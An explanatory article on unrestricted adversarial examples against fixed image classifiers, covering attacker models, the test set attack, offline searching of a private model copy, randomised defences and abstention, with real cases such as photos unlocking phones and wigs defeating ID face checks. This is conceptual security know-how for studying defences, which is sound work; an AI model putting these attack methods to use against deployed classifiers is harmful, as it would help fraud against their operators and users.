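# Unrestricted adversarial examples and the white-box attacker: why a complete defence is held to be impossible

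## The classifier, the attacker and the true label

An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly although the correct label is clear, however the input was made. The classifier might name the object in a photograph, filter email, or decide whether the face in front of a phone belongs to its owner. Most research on adversarial examples concerns a narrower kind, in which an attacker takes an input that the classifier gets right and changes it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gets it wrong. An unrestricted attacker can change the input a great deal, build one from nothing, or find an ordinary one that the classifier gets wrong. Two papers introduced the name in 2018: *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, by Song, Shu and colleagues, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*,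 by Brown, Carlini and colleagues. Researchers still dispute whether any defence against such inputs can be complete when the attacker has a copy of the classifier.

### Two sets of mistakes

A program f in a car sorts camera images of road signs. For every digital image x, it returns one of K labels, such as "stop" or "speed limit". The oracle o is whatever fixes the true label of an image; for road signs, that is the judgement of people who look at it. The oracle gives a label to a photograph of a stop sign at dusk, but not to a square of grey static or a sign so defaced that nobody can tell what it was. The images to which o gives a definite label make up its domain, O. The program f also labels images outside O, including the static.

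*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the word "oracle" differently, to mean the online interface through which an attacker queries a model. That interface returns f(x), the answer that o(x) is used to check.

Song and colleagues define the older kind of adversarial example with a set T of labelled test images, a measure of distance ‖·‖ between images, and a small limit ε:

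A_p = {x ∈ O : for some x′ ∈ T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

A test photograph x′ shows a stop sign, and f correctly labels it "stop". Changing the photograph by no more than ε gives x. If people still see a stop sign in x but f labels it "speed limit", then x is a perturbation-based adversarial example. A common measure of the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, with a limit of, for instance, 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

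The unrestricted set needs much less notation:

A_u = {x ∈ O : f(x) ≠ o(x)}

Here the attacker can make a new stop sign in a different font or a smaller size. If people read it as a stop sign and f does not classify it as one, the new sign belongs to A_u.

Every member of A_p is also a member of A_u, because the condition for A_p includes o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the only condition A_u places on an image in O. Not every member of A_u is in A_p. The newly made sign may resemble no photograph in T, and A_u also includes any ordinary photograph that f got wrong from the start, with no attacker involved. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also counts such errors as adversarial, though its definition is built on perturbations, because a change of zero qualifies wherever the classifier is wrong. Static that f labels "stop" is in neither A_p nor A_u, since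 it has no true label for f to contradict.

Brown and colleagues estimated what fraction of all possible images falls within the distance limit of a test image. They assumed pictures of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values each, 40,152 test images, and a limit of 16 steps up or down. By their count, each pixel can then take at most 32 of its 256 values, or one eighth. With 52,441 pixels, the neighbourhoods of all the test images together hold at most 40,152 × (1/8)^52,441 of all possible images, which is about one in 10^47,354. (The exponent printed in the paper is much smaller and does not follow from the paper's own formula.) Nearly all possible images are static and lie outside O, so this fraction gives no estimate of how many more mistakes A_u contains. But it does show that a guarantee confined to those neighbourhoods covers almost none of the images an attacker could send.

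A defence that left no examples in A_u would leave none in A_p either, but success on A_p transfers poorly to A_u. Song and colleagues reported that their unrestricted attacks on digit and face images succeeded more than 84 per cent of the time against classifiers that others had hardened against small changes, some with mathematical guarantees. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested the best defence then available on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even the small-change problem as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

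### The label that came free

Researchers kept the distance limit for so long partly because it gave them true labels without anyone having to look at the altered pictures. If x lies within ε of x′, and the dataset labels x′ as a stop sign, a researcher can assume x is a stop sign too. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It allows a computer to produce and score attacks automatically. The limit also ruled out the trivial trick of swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog. As Rando and colleagues point out, the swap changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is right.

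Without the limit on perturbation size, an image's true label can't be inferred from its closeness to a known image, so people have to judge it. Song and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pictures of a requested class, which gave each picture an intended label. They showed every picture to five crowd workers, who could also mark it as illegitimate or belonging to no class, and took the majority vote as the true label. As a check, they ran the same procedure on MNIST, where the majority matched the known label 99.6 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues set a stricter rule for their proposed contest, accepting an image only if at least three judges assess it and all of them are certain of its label.

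These choices change which inputs belong to O, and therefore which belong to A_u. Song and colleagues take O to be the images that look realistic to people. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) widen it to any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not, so their O would include a crude but recognisable drawing of a stop sign.

Some later papers use "unrestricted" more narrowly. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, requires the attacker to start from a reference image, and for simplicity leaves out images made from scratch. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) permits large changes as long as the result keeps the meaning of an original image. A defence that withstood every "unrestricted" attack in either sense would still cover only part of A_u.

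### What the attacker knows, and when the model may decline

A white-box attacker has the model's code and parameters and can run it privately. The attacker can therefore calculate how each small change to an image would affect the output, use this to choose which changes to make, and test any number of images without the real system's operator seeing them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, although running the model does not require that data.

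A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its output, which may be a score for every label or just the top label. The operator can also set a query budget, which caps the number of inputs the attacker may send to the deployed model. For example, a phone with Face ID requires a passcode after five failed face matches, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. Even so, black-box attackers often need few queries. NIST reports that recent perturbation attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, and when Gilmer and colleagues drew a random line across MNIST digits, the classifier erred after a median of six queries. The query budget is separate from the attacker's knowledge of the model, so a thief with a perfect copy of the face-matching model could still have only five attempts at the phone.

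The usual reason to assume a white-box attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies it to classifiers: the defender may keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, but should not count on hiding the method. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The white-box attacker is therefore a worst case rather than a typical fraudster. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong and regards black-box attacks as the most practical.

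The defender has an option that the definition of A_u leaves out. A model can abstain, that is, return no label. Brown and colleagues want models that never make a confident mistake, which is a wrong label on an image in O where the model could have abstained:

x ∈ O, f(x) ≠ o(x) and f(x) ≠ "abstain"

A model that always abstains meets this standard but is useless, so they also set a minimum for coverage, the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels. In their contest, which uses pictures of birds and bicycles, a model may abstain on at most 20 per cent of a private set of ordinary images, and without limit on anything else.

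Some commercial systems already abstain routinely, which requires human labour. NIST describes a detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had made most of them by cropping, masking or blurring images, and none showed signs of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The sample held only pages that the detector had marked uncertain, so it does not show how many adversarial examples the detector confidently accepted as legitimate.

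### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on small perturbations mostly defend against a kind of attacker no one had encountered in practice. They classified attackers by whether the attacker chooses the starting point and by which constraints the submitted input must meet. The stop-sign column below is an illustration.

| Action space | Starting point | Condition on the input | With a stop sign |
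|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | No person can detect a change | A given photograph with invisible pixel changes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The particular content survives | The same sign, covered in stickers but legible |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks to a person like a real input | A new sign that no driver would question |
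| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries some required content or function | Any picture of any stop sign, however odd |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Any image at all |

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a convincing real case of indistinguishable perturbation and found none. They were not persuaded by the literature's favourite example, a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, because a vandal can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

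Content-preserving attacks are common. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. The audience wants that specific match but will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television. Spam is a familiar example of a content-constrained attack. The spammer has to deliver the advertisement but can word or draw it in any way, and some spammers compose whole images from scratch to get past the filter. Malware authors are also content-constrained, since they can use any program that runs and delivers its payload.

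The non-suspicious case is less developed. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people whose faces are on a banned list, trying to get one member past cameras while guards watch for anything odd. Any disguise works if it looks like a real, uncovered face. NIST describes a similar case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences through the face check of the identity service ID.me, as part of a US$2.5 million fraud.

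The thief with a stolen phone is the unconstrained attacker, who can hold anything in front of the camera. The consumer group Which? found that a printed photograph fooled the face unlock on 133 of the 208 phones it had tested since October 2022. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports newer tests by the Consumers' Association, in which a photo of the owner unlocked 92 of 133 models still on sale. Only Apple and Google passed on every device. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a phone with Face ID below one in 1,000,000, but that rate does not apply to a thief who prepares a mask.

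These cases differ in how much of A_u matters to the defender. The phone should reject anything other than the owner's live face, so practically every input has a definite true answer, and O covers nearly everything a camera can see. The copyright filter's defender is concerned with a smaller set, the altered versions of one match that the filter classifies as something else. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the defender cares about harmful programs classified as harmless and may not care about the opposite error. Some defenders therefore don't need safety on all of O.

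### Who moves first

Suppose a forger starts printing stop signs in a strange typeface before the carmaker has finished its classifier. The carmaker can photograph the signs, label them and add them to the training data. Gilmer and colleagues make the general point that any attack method that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train on them. If the carmaker releases its classifier f first, the forger can study f and choose any typeface it misreads, so the carmaker must prepare for every typeface in advance. Something similar happened with methods for detecting adversarial images. Several detected existing attacks by their statistical traces, until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks specifically to evade such detectors and, by NIST's count, evaded ten of them.

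Dunn and colleagues tested the alternation on MNIST. They tuned an image generator until its digits fooled a classifier, added 80,000 of those digits to the training data, and trained the classifier further until it labelled almost all of them correctly. Then they went back to the original generator and tuned it against the improved classifier. In the early rounds, the share of generated digits that fooled the classifier rose above 80 per cent each time, and the pattern was the same 30 rounds later. The true share is probably lower, because people in a related test confirmed the intended digit in only about 80 per cent of the images. Thirty rounds on one small dataset cannot prove that tuning will always produce new mistakes, but Dunn and colleagues thought it unlikely to stop doing so, because nothing restricts the generator.

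Operators of a spam filter can retrain it as new spam arrives, but the defender of a fixed model lacks that advantage because the model's answer to a given input never changes during deployment. The defender releases a model f, which may abstain, but not on too many ordinary inputs. The attacker takes a copy of f, searches for as long as patience and computing power allow, and needs to find only one image in O that f confidently misclassifies. The question is whether anyone can make f safe on all of O against such an attacker.

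## The case that no fixed classifier can be defended

The argument that nobody can do this is short. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", which an attacker can reliably break after finding one weak point. He offered this as a reason to study models that change during deployment, and his article contains reasoning and arithmetic but no experiments. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

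1. The model is fixed, so its answer to a given input, or the probability of each answer, does not change during deployment.
2. The model errs somewhere on O, the set of inputs with a definite true label.
3. The attacker may submit any input.
4. The attacker can recognise an error, which requires knowing the true label of a candidate input as well as the model's answer.
5. The attacker can afford to search until an error turns up.

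If all five premises hold, the attacker finds a member of A_u and submits it, and the model misclassifies it. The same input will keep working because the model is fixed. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks a fixed classifier can be defended has to reject at least one premise.

The premise that the model errs somewhere is easy to satisfy. Any x in O on which f and o differ belongs to A_u, so even an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent leaves A_u non-empty. The older set, A_p, can be empty even if the classifier makes mistakes, as long as every mistake lies further than ε from the test images it gets right. Song and colleagues assume that f and o differ somewhere when they set up their definitions.

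### A classifier with nine pixels

There are only 2^9 = 512 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, few enough to list. Suppose the true label is "dark" if at least five pixels are black and "light" otherwise. Counting the black pixels then gives every image a definite label, so O contains all 512.

The classifier f is a single artificial neuron, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Each black corner adds 8 points, each black pixel in the middle of a side adds 10, and a black centre adds 12. The classifier outputs "dark" if the total is 43 or more, and "light" otherwise.

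An attacker with a copy of f can write a short program that runs through all 512 images, counts the black pixels in each, and compares the count with f's answer. The program finds 508 correct answers and four mistakes. This is one of them:

```
■ ■ ■
□ □ □
■ □ ■
```

Five pixels are black, so the image is dark. But f adds up four corners and one side, gets 4 × 8 + 10 = 42, and classifies the image as "light". The other three mistakes are the same image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The attacker now has every image in A_u, even though f is 99.2 per cent accurate.

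### Why nobody lists the inputs of a real classifier

The images of handwritten digits in MNIST measure 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A computer that checked a billion billion images every second would need roughly 3 × 10^210 years to check them all.

The number of possible images is far larger for photographs. For the 229-by-229-pixel pictures that Brown and colleagues considered, their formula, 256^(229²), gives about 10^126,290 possibilities, and three colour channels would triple the exponent. Almost all of these are static, so someone who listed them in order would spend nearly all their time on images with no true label.

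For some small networks, a computer can count the inputs that produce a given answer without listing them. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) start from networks whose inputs and neurons take only the values 0 and 1. They turn each neuron into a logic circuit, join the circuits, and rearrange the result until no two parts feeding the same "and" share an input variable and no two parts feeding the same "or" are ever true together. Counting then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, even though the count covers all 2^n possible inputs for n variables. Their method handles hundreds of input variables, up from dozens in earlier work.

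However, the circuit can be enormous, and compiling even one neuron is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is always fast. Shi and colleagues also measure only how many pixels must flip before f changes its answer, which does not require a true label. Counting f's mistakes would require a second circuit for the oracle. That circuit is easy to build for the rule about five black pixels, but nobody has one for what people would read as a 3, and anyone who had an exact one could use it as the classifier.

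The attacker needs only one member of A_u, so there is no need to count or list them all. To search for one, the attacker can use the model's parameters to work out where it goes wrong, try ordinary inputs until the model misclassifies one, or use an image generator, as Song and colleagues did. They note that an ideal generator would let an attacker "in principle enumerate" every unrestricted adversarial example.

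### Whether a classifier has to err

It is logically possible for f to make no mistakes, and researchers have trained at least one network that makes none. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which a rule fixes every true label. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere the point is on.

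One of their networks computes a score that they could rewrite as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the coefficients α come from the learned parameters. A positive score means "outer". The network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², which is about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 did. For that network A_u is empty, and no attacker can find an error on the two spheres.

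After training on one million points, the same kind of network had more than 300 coefficients out of range, even though it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points and its estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. An attacker who reads the parameters can calculate a misclassified point directly. For example, if the seventh coefficient is 1.1, the point at distance 1 along the seventh rotated axis scores 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so the network places it on the outer sphere, though it lies on the inner one. An attacker who could only try random points would need 100 billion attempts or more on average.

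A more conventional network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, has no such formula. It also made no mistakes on 20 million random points. To attack it, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues started from a point on one sphere, calculated which direction would most increase the network's error, took a small step that way, and moved the point back onto the same sphere so that its true label was still known. They repeated these steps up to 1,000 times and found errors.

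One further run suggests why training so often leaves mistakes behind. The researchers set the simpler network's coefficients to correct values, then trained it as usual. The average error in the network's outputs (the average loss) fell, but the worst case got worse, and after 1,000 training steps the network had adversarial examples again. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a rare mistake hardly affects. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) treats adversarial inputs as an expected result of the statistical nature of training, and therefore recommends estimating how many there are rather than asking whether any exist.

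This suggests that the premise is probably true of trained classifiers, but it does not prove it, and the spheres are much simpler than photographs. The spheres do show that making no errors on 20 million test inputs is poor evidence that a white-box attacker will find none.

### The test set attack

Often the attacker does not need the model's parameters. In the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one, then resubmits it. In their paper on the rules of the game, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this attack as a litmus test for defences against small changes to the input. Every defence they surveyed failed because each misclassified some ordinary images. Many of the defences made more of these errors than an undefended model, so they were easier to attack this way.

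People also fool classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The users didn't need to know anything about the model. Some staged their pictures, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but photographs of a plain granola bar and a traffic cone also fooled the app.

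The expected cost of finding a mistake follows from the error rate r. Suppose each ordinary input has an independent chance r of fooling the model, and let E be the average number of tries up to and including the first mistake. The attacker always makes one try. With probability 1 − r it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. So

E = 1 + (1 − r)E, which gives E = 1/r

Goodfellow uses this to work out what happens to an attacker with m submissions. About 1/r of them go on finding a mistake, and the attacker spends the rest repeating it. The error rate under attack is then roughly

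(m − 1/r) / m

His example is a hypothetical classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier mislabels 2 per cent of ordinary images, and the attacker may submit 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a mislabelled image and can then submit it another 9,950 times, for an error rate of about 99.5 per cent. As the number of submissions m grows, the error rate under attack approaches 100 per cent for any ordinary error rate r above zero.

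Goodfellow also calculates how good the classifier would have to be to hold the attacked rate to 5 per cent, and arrives at an r of roughly 10^-4. That figure is too generous to the defender. The formula subtracts the average wait of 1/r, which makes sense only when m is much larger than 1/r. With r near 10^-4 and 10,000 submissions, some attackers find their mistake early and exploit it thousands of times, while about a third never find one. The exact expected rate is

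1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

| Error rate r | Average tries to the first mistake | Approximate attacked rate, m = 10,000 | Exact attacked rate, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.000105 | about 9,500 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | below zero, so meaningless | 5% |

The defender therefore needs an r near 10^-5, ten times better than Goodfellow's figure. The correction somewhat strengthens his conclusion.

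He adds that for many tasks the Bayes error rate, the lowest any classifier could achieve, is probably well above 10^-4, so no deterministic classifier for them could be reasonably secure. This argument does not apply to unrestricted adversarial examples. A Bayes error rate above zero comes from inputs whose label is uncertain, such as a blur that could be a cat or a dog, and O excludes such inputs. A classifier that copied the oracle would have an error rate of zero on O. The premise that f must err on O therefore has to rest on how trained classifiers perform in practice, not on ambiguity in the data.

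Abstaining affects the calculation only through r. If r counts wrong labels but not abstentions, a model that abstains on many inputs it would have mislabelled has a lower r, and the attacker waits longer. The attacked rate still approaches 100 per cent unless r is zero.

The attacker's goal matters more. The calculation assumes that any mistake will do, but an attacker who wants one particular wrong label has to keep trying until the model gives that label. Goodfellow roughly adjusts for this by dividing r by the number of classes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this gives an r of 0.002, an average of 500 tries, and an attacked rate of about 95 per cent. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence is a separate class, the test set attack achieves very little even against an undefended model.

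An attacker can exploit almost any mistake made by a detector of faked images. Goodfellow imagines a detector that is 99 per cent accurate and a forger who wants to damage a political cause. Many different images would do the same damage, so if the detector misses one fake in a hundred, the forger needs to try only about 100, uploading them from anonymous accounts without risk. The one that gets through can then spread widely, and the detector's approval makes it more credible.

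### Models that answer at random

A fixed model can still behave randomly. It could add fresh noise to each image or sample its answer from a probability distribution, so an input that fools it once may fail the next time. The attacker then has to estimate how often each candidate input works and decide when to stop looking for a better one.

Randomising a classifier's answers gives only limited protection if the probabilities are fixed. Suppose the most likely answer for x, an image of a stop sign, is "speed limit". The probability of "stop" is lower than that of "speed limit", and the two add up to at most 1, so "stop" has a probability below one half. An attacker who keeps submitting x will therefore get a wrong answer more than half the time. If the model can also abstain, a wrong label that is more likely than both the true label and "abstain" guarantees only that the model returns a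 wrong label more than a third of the time.

Goodfellow concludes that randomness can bring the error rate under attack down to 50 per cent at best, unless r is zero. Strictly, this holds only if the model's likeliest label is wrong for some image in O. If a model answered correctly with probability 0.99 on every image in O, r would be 0.01, and an attacker who repeated an image could never push the error rate above 1 per cent. But always taking that model's likeliest answer would give a deterministic model that is right on all of O. The same applies to any random model whose error rate is below one half on every image in O, so a defender who can build one already has a classifier with an empty A_u.

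Randomness can even help an attacker who needs just one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the model draws new random numbers each time and is right with probability p, it is right on all N submissions with probability p^N. With p = 0.99, the chance of at least one mistake passes one half at the 69th submission. If the defender instead draws the random numbers once, before deployment, and keeps them, the model gives the same answer every time, so it is right on all N submissions with probability p. Since p^N is never larger than p, drawing new random numbers for each submission can lower the average chance of withstanding all N but never raise it.

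Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the underlying classifier and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. At every size, including the original design's 100 copies, repeated submissions made the randomised version less accurate than a version with fixed noise.

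Freezing the noise also has a drawback, since any mistake the frozen model makes is permanent. In another of their experiments, freezing also weakened the defence, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove both the noise and any small malicious change. Under a white-box perturbation attack, this defence kept 88 per cent accuracy with fresh noise and 67 per cent with frozen noise. Which version is safer depends partly on whether the attacker needs only one success, like a thief unlocking a phone, or cares about the success rate, like a spammer trying to get messages through.

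### Searching on a private copy

In the calculations above, the attacker finds the mistake by making live submissions, which can be dangerous. Goodfellow describes a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and a face recognition system checks the picture against a list of people with access. An intruder might wear glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system, but each failed attempt risks arrest, and returning repeatedly in different glasses will look suspicious. If the system is on general sale, however, the intruder can buy a copy, test glasses on it at home, and go to the building only after finding a pair that works reliably.

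This is offline screening, and it removes the exploratory phase from the live attack. An attacker who draws ordinary inputs still needs 1/r tries on average, but can make them on their own computer, where the defender cannot see, count or punish them. If the model is deterministic, every live submission can then be a known mistake, so the attacked error rate is 100 per cent from the start, even if m is 1. If the model is random with fixed probabilities, the attacker can run each candidate many times in private and submit the one the model misclassifies most often.

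The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed also lets attackers test any number of images before submitting one, because the rules give them the trained model and all its code. Each team may submit at most ten images a day, since people have to judge them, but a single confident mistake by the model is enough to break the defence.

Searching a private copy of the classifier for mistakes may be quick even if its error rate is very low. At a million inputs per second, 100 billion tries take about 28 hours. Getting the correct labels, which the attacker needs to recognise a mistake, can be harder than the computing. The labels come with the data in the test set attack, and a formula gives them for the two spheres, but an attacker who creates new images may need people to label them. The attacker also needs the private copy to behave like the deployed system.

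### The defender can search as well

The argument seems incomplete because the defender has the same model and had it first. If an attacker can find the mistakes, the defender could find and repair them before deployment.

This works for the nine-pixel classifier. The defender lists the 512 images, sees the four mistakes, and changes the neuron to give 10 points for every black pixel with a threshold of 50. Then f agrees with the count on every image, so the attacker's program prints nothing. A careless repair, such as lowering the original threshold from 43 to 42, would have corrected the four mistakes but created four others, because a black centre and three black sides also total 42, and those images have only four black pixels.

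When listing is infeasible, the two sides no longer face the same task, because the defender has to remove every mistake while the attacker has to find only one that remains. Suppose a classifier has an r of 0.02, spread evenly over a million images that it gets wrong. The defender finds mistakes by drawing ordinary images, and each repair corrects one image and breaks nothing else. After 50 million draws, the defender has found about 63 per cent of the mistakes, and r has fallen to about 0.0074. The attacker now needs about 136 tries on average to find a mistake, up from 50. The defender would need about 720 million draws on average to find all million mistakes.

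In practice, retraining a classifier on one mistake also affects how it labels other images. It may correct thousands of similar mistakes, but it may also introduce new ones. In the digit experiment by Dunn and colleagues, the retuned generator still produced images that the classifier mislabelled after each round of retraining.

Shi and colleagues show that deciding whether a classifier's answer to an image of 0s and 1s survives every change of up to k pixels is coNP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Here, a "no" can be proved with a single altered image, which anyone can check by running the classifier once, but no short proof of a "yes" is known that works in general. Similarly, anyone who knows the true label of an image in O can verify a mistake on it with one run of f, but the absence of mistakes is a claim about every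 image in O.

Such a claim can still be provable in particular cases. For the simpler network on the two spheres, the defender can confirm that it makes no mistakes on any of the infinitely many points by checking that 500 numbers lie between 0.59 and 1. This is possible because the true label follows a mathematical rule that the defender can compare with the network's formula. A defender whose oracle is a panel of people has no such rule.

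Defence is hard largely because the defender must fix the classifier before the attacker begins. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) reverse this order. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples together with the unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen, and only then produces a classifier, which may abstain on some inputs. If the true labelling belongs to a class of rules with bounded VC dimension (a measure of the class's complexity), they guarantee that the classifier will make few errors on the test inputs and abstain on few ordinary ones. The guarantee holds even against a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power. It does not cover a classifier fixed before deployment, such as one installed in a phone or car at the factory. It also allows a small share of errors, whereas the defender of a fixed model needs none.

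## The case that a model can avoid every confident mistake

The most hopeful reply to the impossibility argument is that a model can decline to label an image. If it does so for every image it would get wrong, an attacker has no confident mistake to find. The defender then has to learn where the model is unreliable, which may be easier than making it reliable everywhere.

Brown and colleagues argued that progress against arbitrary inputs is possible, though they conceded that even subtle changes to an image can cause models to make confident mistakes, and that a model which resists one attack may fall to another. They chose a task on which success seemed possible, telling pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. People can do this reliably when the picture is unambiguous, so a reliable method exists even if nobody can write it down. Networks can already score perfectly on ordinary test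 photographs of the two.

### Birds against bicycles

The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed gives attackers full access to each model because the organisers wanted models that make no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes are hard to find. The first defence to go 90 days without a confident mistake wins half the prize pool, and the other half goes to attackers. The 90 days start when the organisers, or the defenders themselves, put up a small prize for breaking the model.

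Some of the rules favour the defender. A model may take up to a minute per image on one graphics processor, so defenders can use slow methods. An image counts only if it shows a real bird or bicycle, whole and unobstructed, that takes up at least half of the picture. A model that labels a painting of a parrot "bicycle" therefore stays in the contest, although the painting would belong to A_u under a broader definition of O.

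Brown and colleagues state the coverage rule inconsistently. In one passage they require 80 per cent accuracy on the private set of ordinary photographs. A model that always answered and was wrong a fifth of the time would meet that requirement. In another passage they require perfect accuracy on 80 per cent of the photographs. The stricter version fits the purpose better, because a model that errs on ordinary photographs would soon lose to an attacker who submitted a few such photographs.

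A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the contest. Two of them search for small pixel changes by querying the model, and the third rotates and shifts the picture. Brown and colleagues expected that some defences would beat these attacks without solving the real problem, and they built one to prove it. Their defence adds random noise to each image and rounds the model's two scores to 0 and 1, without making the model any better at recognising birds. The noise disrupts the attack that follows the boundary between the two answers, because the boundary moves slightly on every run. The rounding hides the gradual changes in score that the other pixel attack relies on.

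Ordinary networks did badly in the warm-up even when they could abstain. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, reproduces the scores of two undefended networks from Google Brain on five tests, all at 80 per cent coverage. Their best scores were 100 and 98.8 per cent, but on two tests neither scored above 8 per cent.

The main contest was to begin once somebody had conclusively beaten the warm-up attacks. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* promised an up-to-date leaderboard. In 2024, almost six years after the announcement, Brown and colleagues' project page still described the warm-up as "currently underway" and the main contest as yet to come. There seems to be no public record that the main contest ever opened or that anyone won the defender's prize.

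The contest therefore offers no evidence that a model can avoid every confident mistake, but it doesn't show that this is impossible either, because attackers never got to try the defences under the full rules. Even a winning defence would have shown only that nobody found a mistake in 90 days.

### Why coverage is the hard part

A program can avoid confident mistakes without learning anything. Suppose it stores a million labelled photographs, returns the stored label when an image matches one of them pixel for pixel, and abstains otherwise. If the stored labels are right, the program is never wrong, and a white-box attacker gains nothing from reading the stored data. But a new photograph will almost never match a stored one exactly, so its coverage of new photographs is close to zero.

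The program could also answer when an image lies close to a stored one. But Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture by a single pixel, which people hardly notice, is a large change by the usual measures of distance. The neighbourhood around each stored image would have to be wide to reach new photographs, and it would then include images of other classes. When they altered the backgrounds of handwritten digits, the new images were so far from the originals that a neighbourhood wide enough to include them would also contain other digits.

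Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a line. The true label of a point is "positive" if it lies in some unknown interval [a, b], and "negative" otherwise. If the training data include positive points, a learner can answer "positive" between the leftmost and rightmost of them, and "negative" at and beyond the nearest negative point on each side. It abstains in the two gaps that remain. This learner never errs, and the gaps shrink as the training data grow.

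If every training point is negative, however, the interval might be very short and lie between any two of them. A learner that must never err then has to abstain on every point it has not seen, much like the lookup table. Ordinary points would rarely fall inside an interval that short, but an attacker who knows where it is can put every point there.

Learning theorists ran into this difficulty before anyone studied adversarial examples. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan asked for learners that make no errors and rarely abstain. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Kivinen showed two years later that learning even rectangles this way takes an exponential number of examples, even without an attacker. Much of the later work has therefore made further assumptions about the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead tolerate a few errors, which lets the learner abstain much less often.

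### A classifier that waits for the attacker

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns a learner that handles inputs in batches. They suggest, for example, that a platform could run its detector of offensive images once a day and set aside suspicious uploads for inspection. The order of events matters:

1. The learner receives n labelled examples from the ordinary distribution and picks a rule h that fits all of them. It picks h from a class C, which also contains the true rule f.
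2. Nature draws n ordinary test inputs. The attacker, who knows f, h, the training data, the test inputs and the learner's algorithm, replaces as many of the test inputs as they like with anything at all.
3. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and chooses a set S. It answers with h on inputs in S and abstains on the rest.

An algorithm called Rejectron chooses S, which at first contains every possible input. The algorithm searches C for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on as many as possible of the test inputs still in S. If these disagreements make up at most a fraction ε of all the test inputs, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it removes from S every input on which c and h disagree, and searches again. Each removal takes out more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so the algorithm makes fewer than 1/ε removals.

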